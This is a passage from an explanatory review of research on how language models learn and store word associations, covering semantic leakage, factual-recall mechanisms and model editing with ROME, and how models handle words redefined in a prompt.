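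Co-occurrence can nevertheless produce abstract structure. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observed that words occur together more often when they are close in a tree of categories. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism". They proved that this alone should make word vectors separate broad categories along their main directions and finer ones along lesser directions. In their example, the vectors first separate animals from plants, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, so a model can represent that an owl is a bird without a special mechanism for categories.

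An association between two words also depends on the other words they occur with. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, removed the co-occurrences between months from a table based on Wikipedia, and the months still formed a ring in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than with others, and this was enough to restore the order. By the same reasoning, deleting every sentence that mentions both "yellow" and "school bus" might not break the link, because other words could still connect them.

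Karkada and colleagues prove their results only for word embeddings, but large language models can also adjust a word's vector to its context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb. When the prompt makes clear that it means the month, the months' vectors form a cleaner ring as they pass through the layers.

### The head start of a likely answer

PMI helps to explain the lexical prior, such as a model's initial preference for "stop" at a red light. Rearranging the definition gives

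$$\ln P(c\mid w)=\ln P(c)+\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)$$

The first term on the right measures how common *c* is overall, and the second measures how strongly it is associated with *w*. Of the 1,000 windows that contain "doctor", 200 also contain "hospital" and one contains "forest". A program that used only these counts would score "hospital" ln 200, or about 5.3 points, higher than "forest". Logits use the same logarithmic scale, so a prompt that redefines "doctor" to mean "forest" must overcome a gap of this kind. The number is only an illustration, because a real model takes the whole prompt into account.

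Nearly all of that lead comes from the association, since "hospital" and "forest" are about equally common. The first term matters more when two candidates differ greatly in frequency. A word a thousand times rarer than its competitor starts 6.9 points behind.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the probability of a word sequence affects tasks in which it should be irrelevant. One task was to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The correct answer follows from the rule, however unusual the resulting words are. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable. McCoy and colleagues argue that accuracy depends on how common the task is, how probable the input is and how probable the correct output is.

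In 2024, the same team repeated the tests with o1, an OpenAI model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate on probable examples and needed less reasoning to solve them. Current reasoning models are much stronger, and a simple cipher may no longer be hard enough to reveal a difference. That wouldn't prove the bias is gone, because a model can still start with a strong bias toward the likely answer and correct it while reasoning.

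### Measuring the influence of yellow

Gonen and colleagues call the school bus answer semantic leakage, because an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the answer. They wrote 109 prompts to test for it. Many resemble "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", which GPT-4o completed with "eucalyptus leaves". Others contain idioms. In one, a woman gets cold feet when it is her turn to speak, and a day later she stays at home because of an injury. GPT-4o completed the sentence by writing that she had hurt her ankle.

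Each prompt has a control version without the irrelevant concept, such as "His favorite food is". A separate program turns the concept and the two answers into vectors and checks which answer is more similar to the concept:

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the test answer is closer}\\ 0.5 & \text{if both are equally close}\\ 0 & \text{if the control answer is closer}\end{cases}$$

The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage. If the concept had no influence, the test answer would be closer about half the time by chance, so the baseline is 50%.

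Gonen and colleagues tested 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They used four randomness settings, ten runs of each prompt where possible, and three measures of similarity. Every model scored above 50% on every measure, with averages between 61.2% and 85.5%. Llama models that Meta had tuned to follow instructions leaked more than the untuned versions. The table shows this for BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token.

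| Model | Untuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for Llama 2 13B. Gonen and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that instruction tuning rewards answers that seem informative, and "school bus driver" is more specific than "teacher". If they are right, instruction tuning has mixed effects on brittleness, because Zheng and colleagues found that it made models more robust to unusual token splits.

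If the answers that didn't leak were as good as coin tosses, a Leak-Rate of 76% would mean that about 52% of the answers leaked, not 76%, because a leaked share of *s* gives a rate of *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. The score also counts a barely noticeable shift the same as an answer as blatant as "school bus driver". Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also noticed the effect when they compared the answers of the tuned Llama 3 70B model. Their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, while the automatic measures gave between 71.2% and 77.3%, so the automatic measures may overstate the effect somewhat.

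In the Llama models, leakage was highest when the model always chose the most probable token. The leaked answer is therefore often an error that the model repeats from run to run, rather than an accident of random sampling.

Leakage is plausibly linked to co-occurrence, but the evidence is still indirect. Gonen and colleagues attribute leakage to associations learned in training, but they measured how similar the answers were to the concepts, not how often the words had occurred together in the training text. A more direct test would check whether word pairs with a higher PMI leak more.

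### Is it a fault or a reasonable guess?

A liking for yellow is weak evidence that a man drives a school bus, even if the two are linked. Suppose that one worker in 500 drives a school bus, and that a liking for yellow is twice as common among these drivers as among other workers. Learning that a man likes yellow then raises the chance that he drives a school bus from 0.2% to about 0.4%. "School bus driver" is therefore a poor guess, even when the model has no other information about him.

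The reply is more convincing if the model is predicting a text rather than guessing a fact about a person. A writer who says that someone likes yellow and next mentions his job may well intend a connection. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger connection than natural text would contain, but they compare each model with itself, not with people completing the same sentences. The Leak-Rate therefore shows that the concept influences the answer, but not how much of that influence is excessive.

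Results from smaller models also suggest that less leakage isn't always better. In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the original prompts and on 720 new ones about colours. On the colour prompts, the BERTScore Leak-Rate was 60.7% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 71.8% for 1.5 billion, 77.4% for 3 billion and 73.4% for 7 billion. The smallest model scored low partly because it ignored the colour. Whether a house was black, green, brown or orange, it wrote that a woman saw a tree in the yard. The largest model wrote a different continuation for each colour, and when the house was brown, the woman saw a squirrel on the roof.

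Larger models did not consistently leak more in Smilga's study, although *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), which tests whether a model's creative writing gives away information it must hide, cites the study as evidence that they do. The 3-billion-parameter model had a higher leakage rate than the largest one in three of four comparisons. Smilga attributes much of the smaller model's score to a habit of repeating words from the prompt, such as putting tangerine orange candles on a tangerine orange cake. The largest model was also a compressed version, so differences between the two may not be due to size alone.

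*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, October 2026) tested another version of the reply, that the model builds a profile of the person it has just read about. It split the concept and the question between two people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". If the model were only building a profile of Michael, Henry's liking for koalas should not affect the answer. But all nine models had Leak-Rates well above 50%, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

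This is strong evidence that leakage doesn't require a profile. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model treats the sentences of a text as related, because Henry and Michael still appear side by side in a very short text. Placing the koalas in an unrelated document earlier in a long prompt would be a better test of that idea. Chen and colleagues used short prompts to isolate the effect of one concept.

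They also tested whether a scene can influence the models' guesses about someone's gender. Some prompts said that a person had shopped at a cosmetics store, and others only that the person had walked past one. When the person merely encountered something stereotypically linked with women, the models answered "female" or similar in 34.8% of cases, compared with 14.2% after neutral control sentences. Across all the stereotypically female and male concepts, a mere encounter shifted the answers 73% as much as direct involvement did.

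The probabilities showed the same pattern. In four models without instruction tuning, Chen and colleagues measured how the scene changed the odds that the next word was "she" rather than "he". On average, the log-odds moved towards the stereotype by 0.81 when the person was directly involved and by 0.66 when the person was not. These shifts multiply the odds by about 2.2 and 1.9. Direct involvement should matter far more, since many people walk past a shop without going in. Such a shift may be harmless in a short story, but it would cause errors in a program that infers facts about people from text.

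The strongest commercial model in the study was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, so the results don't show how much the leading models of 2026 leak. The instructions may also have hidden some good judgement. In about a third of its replies to the original wording, Gemini commented on the sentence instead of completing it, and once called it a trick question. Chen and colleagues then told it to supply only the missing words, which made the answers comparable but stopped the model from pointing out that the prompt didn't contain enough information.

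An association is harder to defend as a reasonable guess when the prompt explicitly rules it out. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models told to avoid a concept rarely named it, but their answers were still closer to it in meaning than answers to prompts that had never mentioned it. The instruction has to name the concept to forbid it, which may itself bring in the associations. More specific instructions can sometimes help. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) found that irrelevant emotional wording affected the tone of a model's answer, and that targeted prompting reduced the effect, particularly in instruction-tuned models.

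## Where lasting knowledge about a word is stored: the Space Needle and Seattle

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't mention the city, so the connection must come from the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Texts about the tower often name the city, and this co-occurrence helps explain why the model learned the connection, but not where the model stores it or how it gets from "Space Needle" to "Seattle".

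GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Space Needle" into ` Space`, ` Need` and `le`, none of which relates to a tower. The model has to combine them at `le`, a step called detokenisation, before its internal state there can identify the landmark.

### Keys and values in the MLP

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating each row of an MLP's first matrix as a key and the matching row of its second matrix as a value. Leaving out a constant term, the MLP then computes

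$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i,\qquad f(z)=\max(0,z)$$

The larger the dot product of the vector *x* with the key $k_i$, the more of the value $v_i$ the layer adds to the residual stream. If an MLP has three keys whose dot products with *x* are 2, −1 and 0.5, the output is $2v_1+0.5v_3$. The second value contributes nothing because its key's dot product with *x* is negative.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied what the keys match in a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 stretches of training text that best matched each one, and asked graduate students what these had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in layer 1 matched text ending in "substitutes", while one in layer 16 matched text about television shows. The patterns were mostly in the wording in the first nine layers and mostly in the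 subject matter in the rest.

The values were harder to interpret. The top-ranked token for one value in layer 15 was "part", which was the next word in 92% of its key's 50 best-fitting texts, such as one ending "owing in large". Such clear cases are rare. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the next word of its key's best-fitting text at most 3.5% of the time. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the connection is real, but very few values simply hold the next word.

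They also found that a layer combines many entries to produce an output, although the word "memory" suggests one entry per fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, so hundreds of values contributed to each output. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of these layers.

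### Tracing Seattle

Finding keys that match a topic doesn't establish that the model uses them to answer "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that needs three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers store every internal vector.
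2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the name, so that the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one vector from the clean run, at a chosen token and layer, and let the model finish.

The effect of that vector is how much of the answer comes back:

$$\text{effect}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

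*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which adding noise to the name "Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one vector raises that probability again, the vector contained enough information about the tower for the remaining layers to predict "Seattle".

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Vectors at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model produces the answer there.

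They then restored the outputs of the two parts of a layer separately. At the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They also restored an early vector while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. The early vector then had hardly any effect, so those MLPs must add something that the correct answer depends on. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the tower at `le`, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

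### Enrich, ask, extract

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied the same process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They blocked attention between positions to see when information has to move between them, rather than asking which vectors contain it. Their account, which they tested on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, has three steps.

The model's early layers first add a lot of information related to the subject at the last token of its name. Geva, Bastings and colleagues decoded the vector at that position into its 50 highest-scoring tokens and measured what share of them, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of early MLPs to zero reduced it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

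Their examples suggest that this step adds associations, true or not. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list includes "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, it includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A measure based on words from Wikipedia paragraphs also can't distinguish knowledge from co-occurrence, so "attribute", their term for these tokens, is slightly too strong.

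Next, the last position receives information from the rest of the prompt, and after that from the subject. In the Space Needle prompt, the words "is in downtown" indicate that the answer should be a city and not, say, an architect. Blocking the last position's attention to such words over several neighbouring layers lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking its attention to the subject had its largest effect in later layers, where it lowered that probability by up to 60%.

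Finally, attention extracts the answer. In 68.2% of GPT-2's correct answers, the attention output of at least one layer, decoded at the last position, had the right token at the top, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. In the vector at the name, the right token ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention was not simply passing on that vector's top prediction.

This part of the account conflicts with a strict division in which MLPs store facts and attention moves them, because at least part of what the model knows about a name is in the weights of attention heads. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's weights linked a token of the subject to the answer. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes one such head, which passes a country's name to the last position and can also convert it to the capital. The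 head produced some correct capitals even when its input was only the country's embedding.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing a fact in a model. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters one MLP so that the model gives Paris as the Space Needle's location. They treat the MLP's second matrix, *W*, as a memory that returns a value *v* = *Wk* for each key *k*. A key here is the whole list of activations $f(x\cdot k_i)$ inside the MLP, rather than a single row of the first matrix.

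To get the key for the Space Needle, $k_*$, they put 50 short random texts in front of the name, record the activations at its last token and average them. The new value, $v_*$, comes from a search. An optimiser looks for an output vector that makes "Paris" likely after the prompt, but leaves the predictions after "Space Needle is a" almost unchanged, so that the tower stays a tower. The last step changes the matrix:

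$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix *C* records how activations vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat Wk_*=v_*$, which is the new fact. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

$$\hat Wk-Wk=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*)$$

The fraction measures how similar the two keys are after adjusting for common patterns. If it is 0.1 for another tower, that tower's output moves a tenth as far in the same direction. The edit is called rank-one because every change it makes lies along that single direction. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this form to identify which layer someone has edited.

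Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other editing methods on a set of false facts, and the table gives their results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The last column shows how often it still preferred the right answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects |
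|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND (a trained editing network) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME is clearly the best of these methods at changing one subject without changing its neighbours. The rephrased column somewhat overstates its success, because it counts any preference for the new answer, however slight. On average, the new answer was 97.9 percentage points more probable than the old one in the edited prompt, but 62.7 points more probable in rephrased prompts.

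The edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. In the formula, the new value appears only for keys similar to the one at the end of "Space Needle". A prompt that begins with Seattle produces a different key, so the old association remains in place.

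Even when an edit spreads to new sentences, the model may make up the details. After Meng and colleagues edited a model to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The claim fits the edit, but it looks more like a common association with "medicine" than part of a revised biography.

### Editing where the fact wasn't found

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers as confirmation that facts are stored there. But they had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison fact by fact, tracing 652 facts in GPT-J, where ROME normally edits layer 6. Many of the facts traced to other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing layer 6 should work best for the facts traced to that layer.

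The tracing effect did not predict how well an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was −0.13, slightly in the wrong direction, and in most other layers it was close to zero. A statistical model that used only the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement in every layer tested except the last. Almost every edit succeeded, wherever the fact was, so these results left little variation for tracing to explain. The original claim still fails, because Hase and colleagues also tried less reliable editing methods and different goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage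 points. It did best when the task was to force the right answer out of a noisy name, which is almost the same as tracing itself.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. The residual stream makes this plausible, since a large enough addition in one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. But the layers would have to be fairly interchangeable. Meng and colleagues rely on evidence that reordering layers makes little difference, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that swapping them arbitrarily does great damage. They leave the question open.

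Hase and colleagues accept that tracing shows where the information is during a run, but argue that this needn't be the best place to change it. Tracing also drew attention to the last token of the name, where edits do work better on average than at other tokens.

That seems right, and it limits what can be concluded from ROME. A successful edit shows that a layer can supply "Paris" in a form that later layers can use. It is weak evidence that the same layer supplied "Seattle" before the edit, especially since an optimiser found the new value by searching for a vector that produced "Paris".

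### How much meaning is in the embedding?

These edits leave the input embeddings unchanged. Measurements by Geva, Bastings and colleagues suggest that the embeddings hold only a small part of a model's information about a name, although people often describe them as the place where a model stores the meanings of words. When the researchers averaged the embeddings of a subject's tokens and decoded the result, only 4.1% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J were related to the subject. The best single token of each name gave 19.3% and 28.6%, still well below the rates at later layers.

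In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) went further and trained models whose embeddings couldn't learn any meaning. He drew each token as a small black-and-white picture of its characters, compressed the picture into a vector and kept that vector fixed during training. These vectors group tokens by features such as length. The models, with up to 0.5 billion parameters, learned to predict text about as well as otherwise identical models with ordinary embeddings.

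Pictures of characters carry some information about meaning, since related words such as "walk" and "walked" look alike. Bochkov therefore also tried pictures of random noise, which only distinguish one token from another. That model still learned, but took five to ten times as long.

He also claims that fixed embeddings improve reasoning, but his results don't support this. On MMLU, a broad test with four possible answers per question, one model with fixed embeddings scored 22.29% and its ordinary counterpart scored 11.37%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so neither is evidence of reasoning. The lower one may just mean that the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

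The noise experiment helps explain ` SolidGoldMagikarp`. Every embedding in Bochkov's noise model was as uninformative as that of an under-trained token, yet the model could learn to use them, because an embedding only has to identify its token. The problem with an under-trained token is that it appeared in too few training examples for the layers to learn how to respond to it.

An ordinary model may not store all its knowledge about words in its layers, even though layers can hold it. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examined how well models identify who did what to whom in a sentence. When the embeddings could adapt to the task, trained layers beat randomly initialised ones by 12 to 19 points in the two larger models. When the embeddings of all tokens but one were fixed, the lead shrank to 3 or 4 points. This is still a real difference, but much of what looked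 like knowledge in the layers came from adjusting the embeddings. The restriction was severe, so the smaller figure may understate what the layers contain.

Words with several senses make it easier to see what the embedding contributes and what the layers add. "Bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank", so anything that separates the two senses must come from the layers, after attention has brought in information from the preceding word. Karkada and colleagues measured a similar effect in the months, whose representations form a ring that becomes cleaner once the context rules out the verb "may".

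In "The bank was muddy", the clue "muddy" comes after "bank", so attention can't carry it back to "bank" and the model has to work out the word's sense later.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

A prompt can contradict the answer stored in a model's weights. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) wrote prompts which state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. A model can answer "Warsaw" from its weights or "London" from the prompt. They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others, which gave 62,992 prompts.

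The models gave the stored capital more often when the country was common in the training text. They were also less likely to switch to a common city, such as Beijing, than to an obscure one, such as Palikir, perhaps because a well-known capital is already too closely linked to its own country. Larger models gave the stored answer more often, but the largest in that comparison had 2.8 billion parameters, and the trend may not hold for current models, which developers train heavily to follow the prompt.

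Because the residual stream is a sum, Yu and colleagues could also measure how each attention head affects the choice. If head *h* adds the vector $o_h$ at the last position, and *u* stands for a city's output vector, its contribution is

$$\Delta_h=o_h\cdot(u_{\text{London}}-u_{\text{Warsaw}})$$

A positive value favours the prompt and a negative one favours the stored fact. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, the researchers picked out one "memory head" in layer 15 and one "in-context head" in layer 19. Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 made the model give the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the stored city 4%.

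That is a striking result for a change to a single head, but the negative factor reverses the head's effect rather than just silencing it, so the head now makes "Warsaw" less likely. The head also promoted geographical words in general, and the mechanism didn't necessarily carry over to other kinds of facts. Making the model favour its stored answer was harder.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts, in prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The smallest GPT-2 ranked the false answer (here "Google") above the true one ("Apple") in 96% of 10,000 cases. Although the prompt begins with "Redefine", it changes a fact about the iPhone rather than the meaning of the word. The model can also get the expected answer by copying the end of the first sentence, so the 96% doesn't show that it understood the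 instruction.

In the early layers, Ortu and colleagues found "Apple" mainly at the position of "iPhone", as the account of enrichment predicts, and "Google" at its own position in the false sentence. Attention was the main mechanism that then moved both to the end of the prompt. The most active heads all attended to "Google". Those that favoured "Apple", the true answer, did so mainly by lowering the logit of "Google". So a head can support a stored fact without retrieving it, and "memory head" may be a misleading name for such a head.

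*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) also reports memory heads and context heads, in GPT-2 XL. When the context contained both the true answer and a false one, the model chose the true one 97.6% of the time. But it copied this answer from the context and no longer extracted it from the subject. The stored knowledge apparently helped it choose which answer to copy. The model can therefore reach the same correct output by different routes, depending on what else is in the prompt.

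Later studies found a less clear division between the two kinds of head. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues on the ParaConflict benchmark, in which heads switched between the two roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Adjusting one head is therefore not a dependable way to make a model follow its prompt.

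In all these cases, two answers to one question compete. When a word is redefined, as when a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", the new meaning competes with everything the model associates with the word. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) uses activation patching to study what the model loses when this happens.

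## A familiar word redefined in the prompt: "doctor" means "forest"

In training, a model learns a lexical prior for a familiar word from the words that usually surround it. If that prior interferes with a new definition in the prompt, the model should have more trouble applying the definition to a familiar word than to an invented one, which has no usual meaning and so leaves little to override.

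*WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) compared invented words with redefined familiar ones, using puzzles about pronouns. In one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the model has to work out that "they" means the councilmen. One version of the puzzle replaced "feared" with the invented word "plested" and supplied a definition (to be scared of something, or want to avoid it). Another version gave the same definition to an existing English word with a different meaning.

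To score an answer, they put each candidate in place of the pronoun and checked which one made the rest of the sentence, followed by the definition, more probable. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for Google's PaLM-540B, the largest model in the study, with five solved examples in the prompt:

| Version of the puzzle | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Original word | 95.6% | 85.8% |
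| Invented word with a definition | 78.6% | 68.5% |
| Familiar word with a new definition | 75.6% | 60.4% |
| Invented word without a definition | 52.0% | 51.9% |

Eisenschlos and colleagues also tried putting the definition first, and using a synonym instead of a definition. Scores were lower with familiar words than with invented ones in all eight comparisons, by between 0.4 and 8.1 points. Replacing the original word with an invented one lowered scores by about 17 points on both sets of puzzles. Most of the difficulty in 2022 therefore came from having to use a definition at all, and the familiar word's old meaning made it somewhat worse.

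### The redefinition task, then and now

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winning entry contains 1,244 items. For example, one item says "Redefine π as 462" and then asks for the first digit of π. The model chooses between 4 and 3. People who checked a sample of the items for the organisers agreed with the expected answer every time.

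*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest model did worse than the smallest in every series tested. All the smallest models scored above chance, while more than half of the largest scored at or below it. McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. That fits the results on capital cities, where larger models more often answered "Warsaw" after the prompt had moved Poland's capital to London. The small models' scores may overstate how well they handle redefinitions, though. A model that barely knows π and tends to repeat digits from the prompt could choose 4 without following the instruction.

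*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that the decline in accuracy reversed in large enough models on six of the contest's eleven winning tasks. With one solved example in the prompt, accuracy on each of the eleven either recovered in this way or stayed roughly flat as models grew.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested current models on the 1,244 items. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions, both GPT models used the usual meaning on about 98% of the items, so their high scores don't come from a weak grasp of the usual meanings.

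Some language models now follow explicit redefinitions, but DeepSeek's result shows that this still depends heavily on the model. The task is also easy, since the definition is short and comes right before the question. The items have been public for years, and some may have ended up in training data. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) reports that three frontier models kept reverting to the usual meanings of redefined operators in logic and circuit problems, although it used only 30 problems, all designed to mislead the models.

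### Redefined constants and units

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, made the redefinition task harder by using increasingly far-fetched values and increasingly difficult questions. They redefined 15 constants. π, for example, became 4.5, then 500, then −10, and in other prompts it took the value of another constant, such as Planck's constant. The questions had three levels of difficulty: the first digit of π, π multiplied by 3, and the surface area of the Earth. A second set of prompts redefined units, for example by giving a minute 100 seconds.

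An answer counts as anchored if the model answered correctly before the redefinition and still gives the old value afterwards. The table shows how often three Llama 3 models gave anchored answers when they wrote their answers freely, with the hardest redefinitions of each type.

| New value | Question | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrealistic number | First digit | 0% | 7% | 0% |
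| An unrealistic number | One calculation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An unrealistic number | Several steps | 13% | 13% | 27% |
| Another constant's value | First digit | 20% | 33% | 27% |
| Another constant's value | One calculation | 27% | 13% | 7% |
| Another constant's value | Several steps | 20% | 33% | 53% |

Each percentage is based on only 15 questions, so one answer changes it by about 7 points. Stringli and colleagues conclude from all 19 models they tested that larger models anchor more. In this model family, that trend is clear only for questions that need several steps.

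Even there, the measure is biased against large models. A small model that couldn't calculate the Earth's surface area before the redefinition has no correct answer to anchor to, so its wrong answer is counted as another kind of error. Stringli and colleagues found that on the hardest questions, particularly after swaps, models that had done better before the redefinition also anchored more afterwards. We would expect this if larger models had more correct answers to anchor to.

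It's also debatable whether the surface area should change. Giving the symbol π a new value doesn't make the planet any bigger, so a model that still answers 510 million square kilometres may have understood the redefinition. Asking for the first digit of π avoids this ambiguity. On that question, after the hardest swaps, Amazon's Titan Large anchored 60% of the time and Claude Opus 47%. Those are clear failures, but both models are now well out of date.

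### How far the old meaning pulls

Wang measured whether a model followed a definition easily or only barely, which a right-or-wrong score doesn't show. The method is based on the Stroop task, a psychology experiment in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slower when the word names a different colour.

Each of Wang's items has a familiar word, a target that the prompt gives as its new meaning, and a distractor that goes with the old meaning. For "doctor", the target is "forest" and the distractor is "hospital". The conflict prompt says that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks the model to complete "Using only this glossary, a word related to 'doctor' is". The neutral prompt is the same except that a vague word, such as "class", replaces "doctor" in both places. For each prompt *x*, Wang computes the margin

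$$S(x)=\log P(\text{target}\mid x)-\log P(\text{distractor}\mid x)$$

and defines interference as the average margin over several neutral words minus the margin in the conflict prompt:

$$\Delta=\overline{S}(x_{\text{neutral}})-S(x_{\text{conflict}})$$

In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, the neutral margin averages 16.64 and the conflict margin is 8.03, so the interference is 8.61. These are natural logarithms, so "forest" is about 17 million times as probable as "hospital" in the neutral prompts and about 3,000 times as probable in the conflict prompt. The old meaning of "doctor" reduces the odds by a factor of more than 5,000, but "forest" is still more probable, so a test that checked only which word was more probable would miss the effect.

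"Forest" is an odd answer to the question, because if "doctor" means "forest", a related word might be "tree". A model can produce "forest" by copying the definition, so a high margin is weak evidence that it has understood the new meaning. But the model can also copy the definition in the neutral prompt, so copying doesn't explain why the margin shrinks when the word is "doctor".

Wang tested 176 words, each in four kinds of prompt, on 11 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference was positive in every model, from 1.31 to 2.71, which corresponds to cutting the odds by a factor of about 4 to 15. The "doctor" example is therefore much more dramatic than a typical case. Interference also depended on the kind of redefinition:

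| Redefinition | Example | Distractor | Average interference | Prompts with interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 | 70% |
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 3.97 | 92% |
| Another sense or a name | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 | 86% |
| Technical sense | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 | 84% |

Opposites gave the weakest effect, and in one model, the tuned Gemma-2-9B, the average was slightly negative. This may be due to the question rather than the words. The prompt asks for "a synonym of" the word for opposites, but for "a word related to" it for the other three kinds. Wang acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

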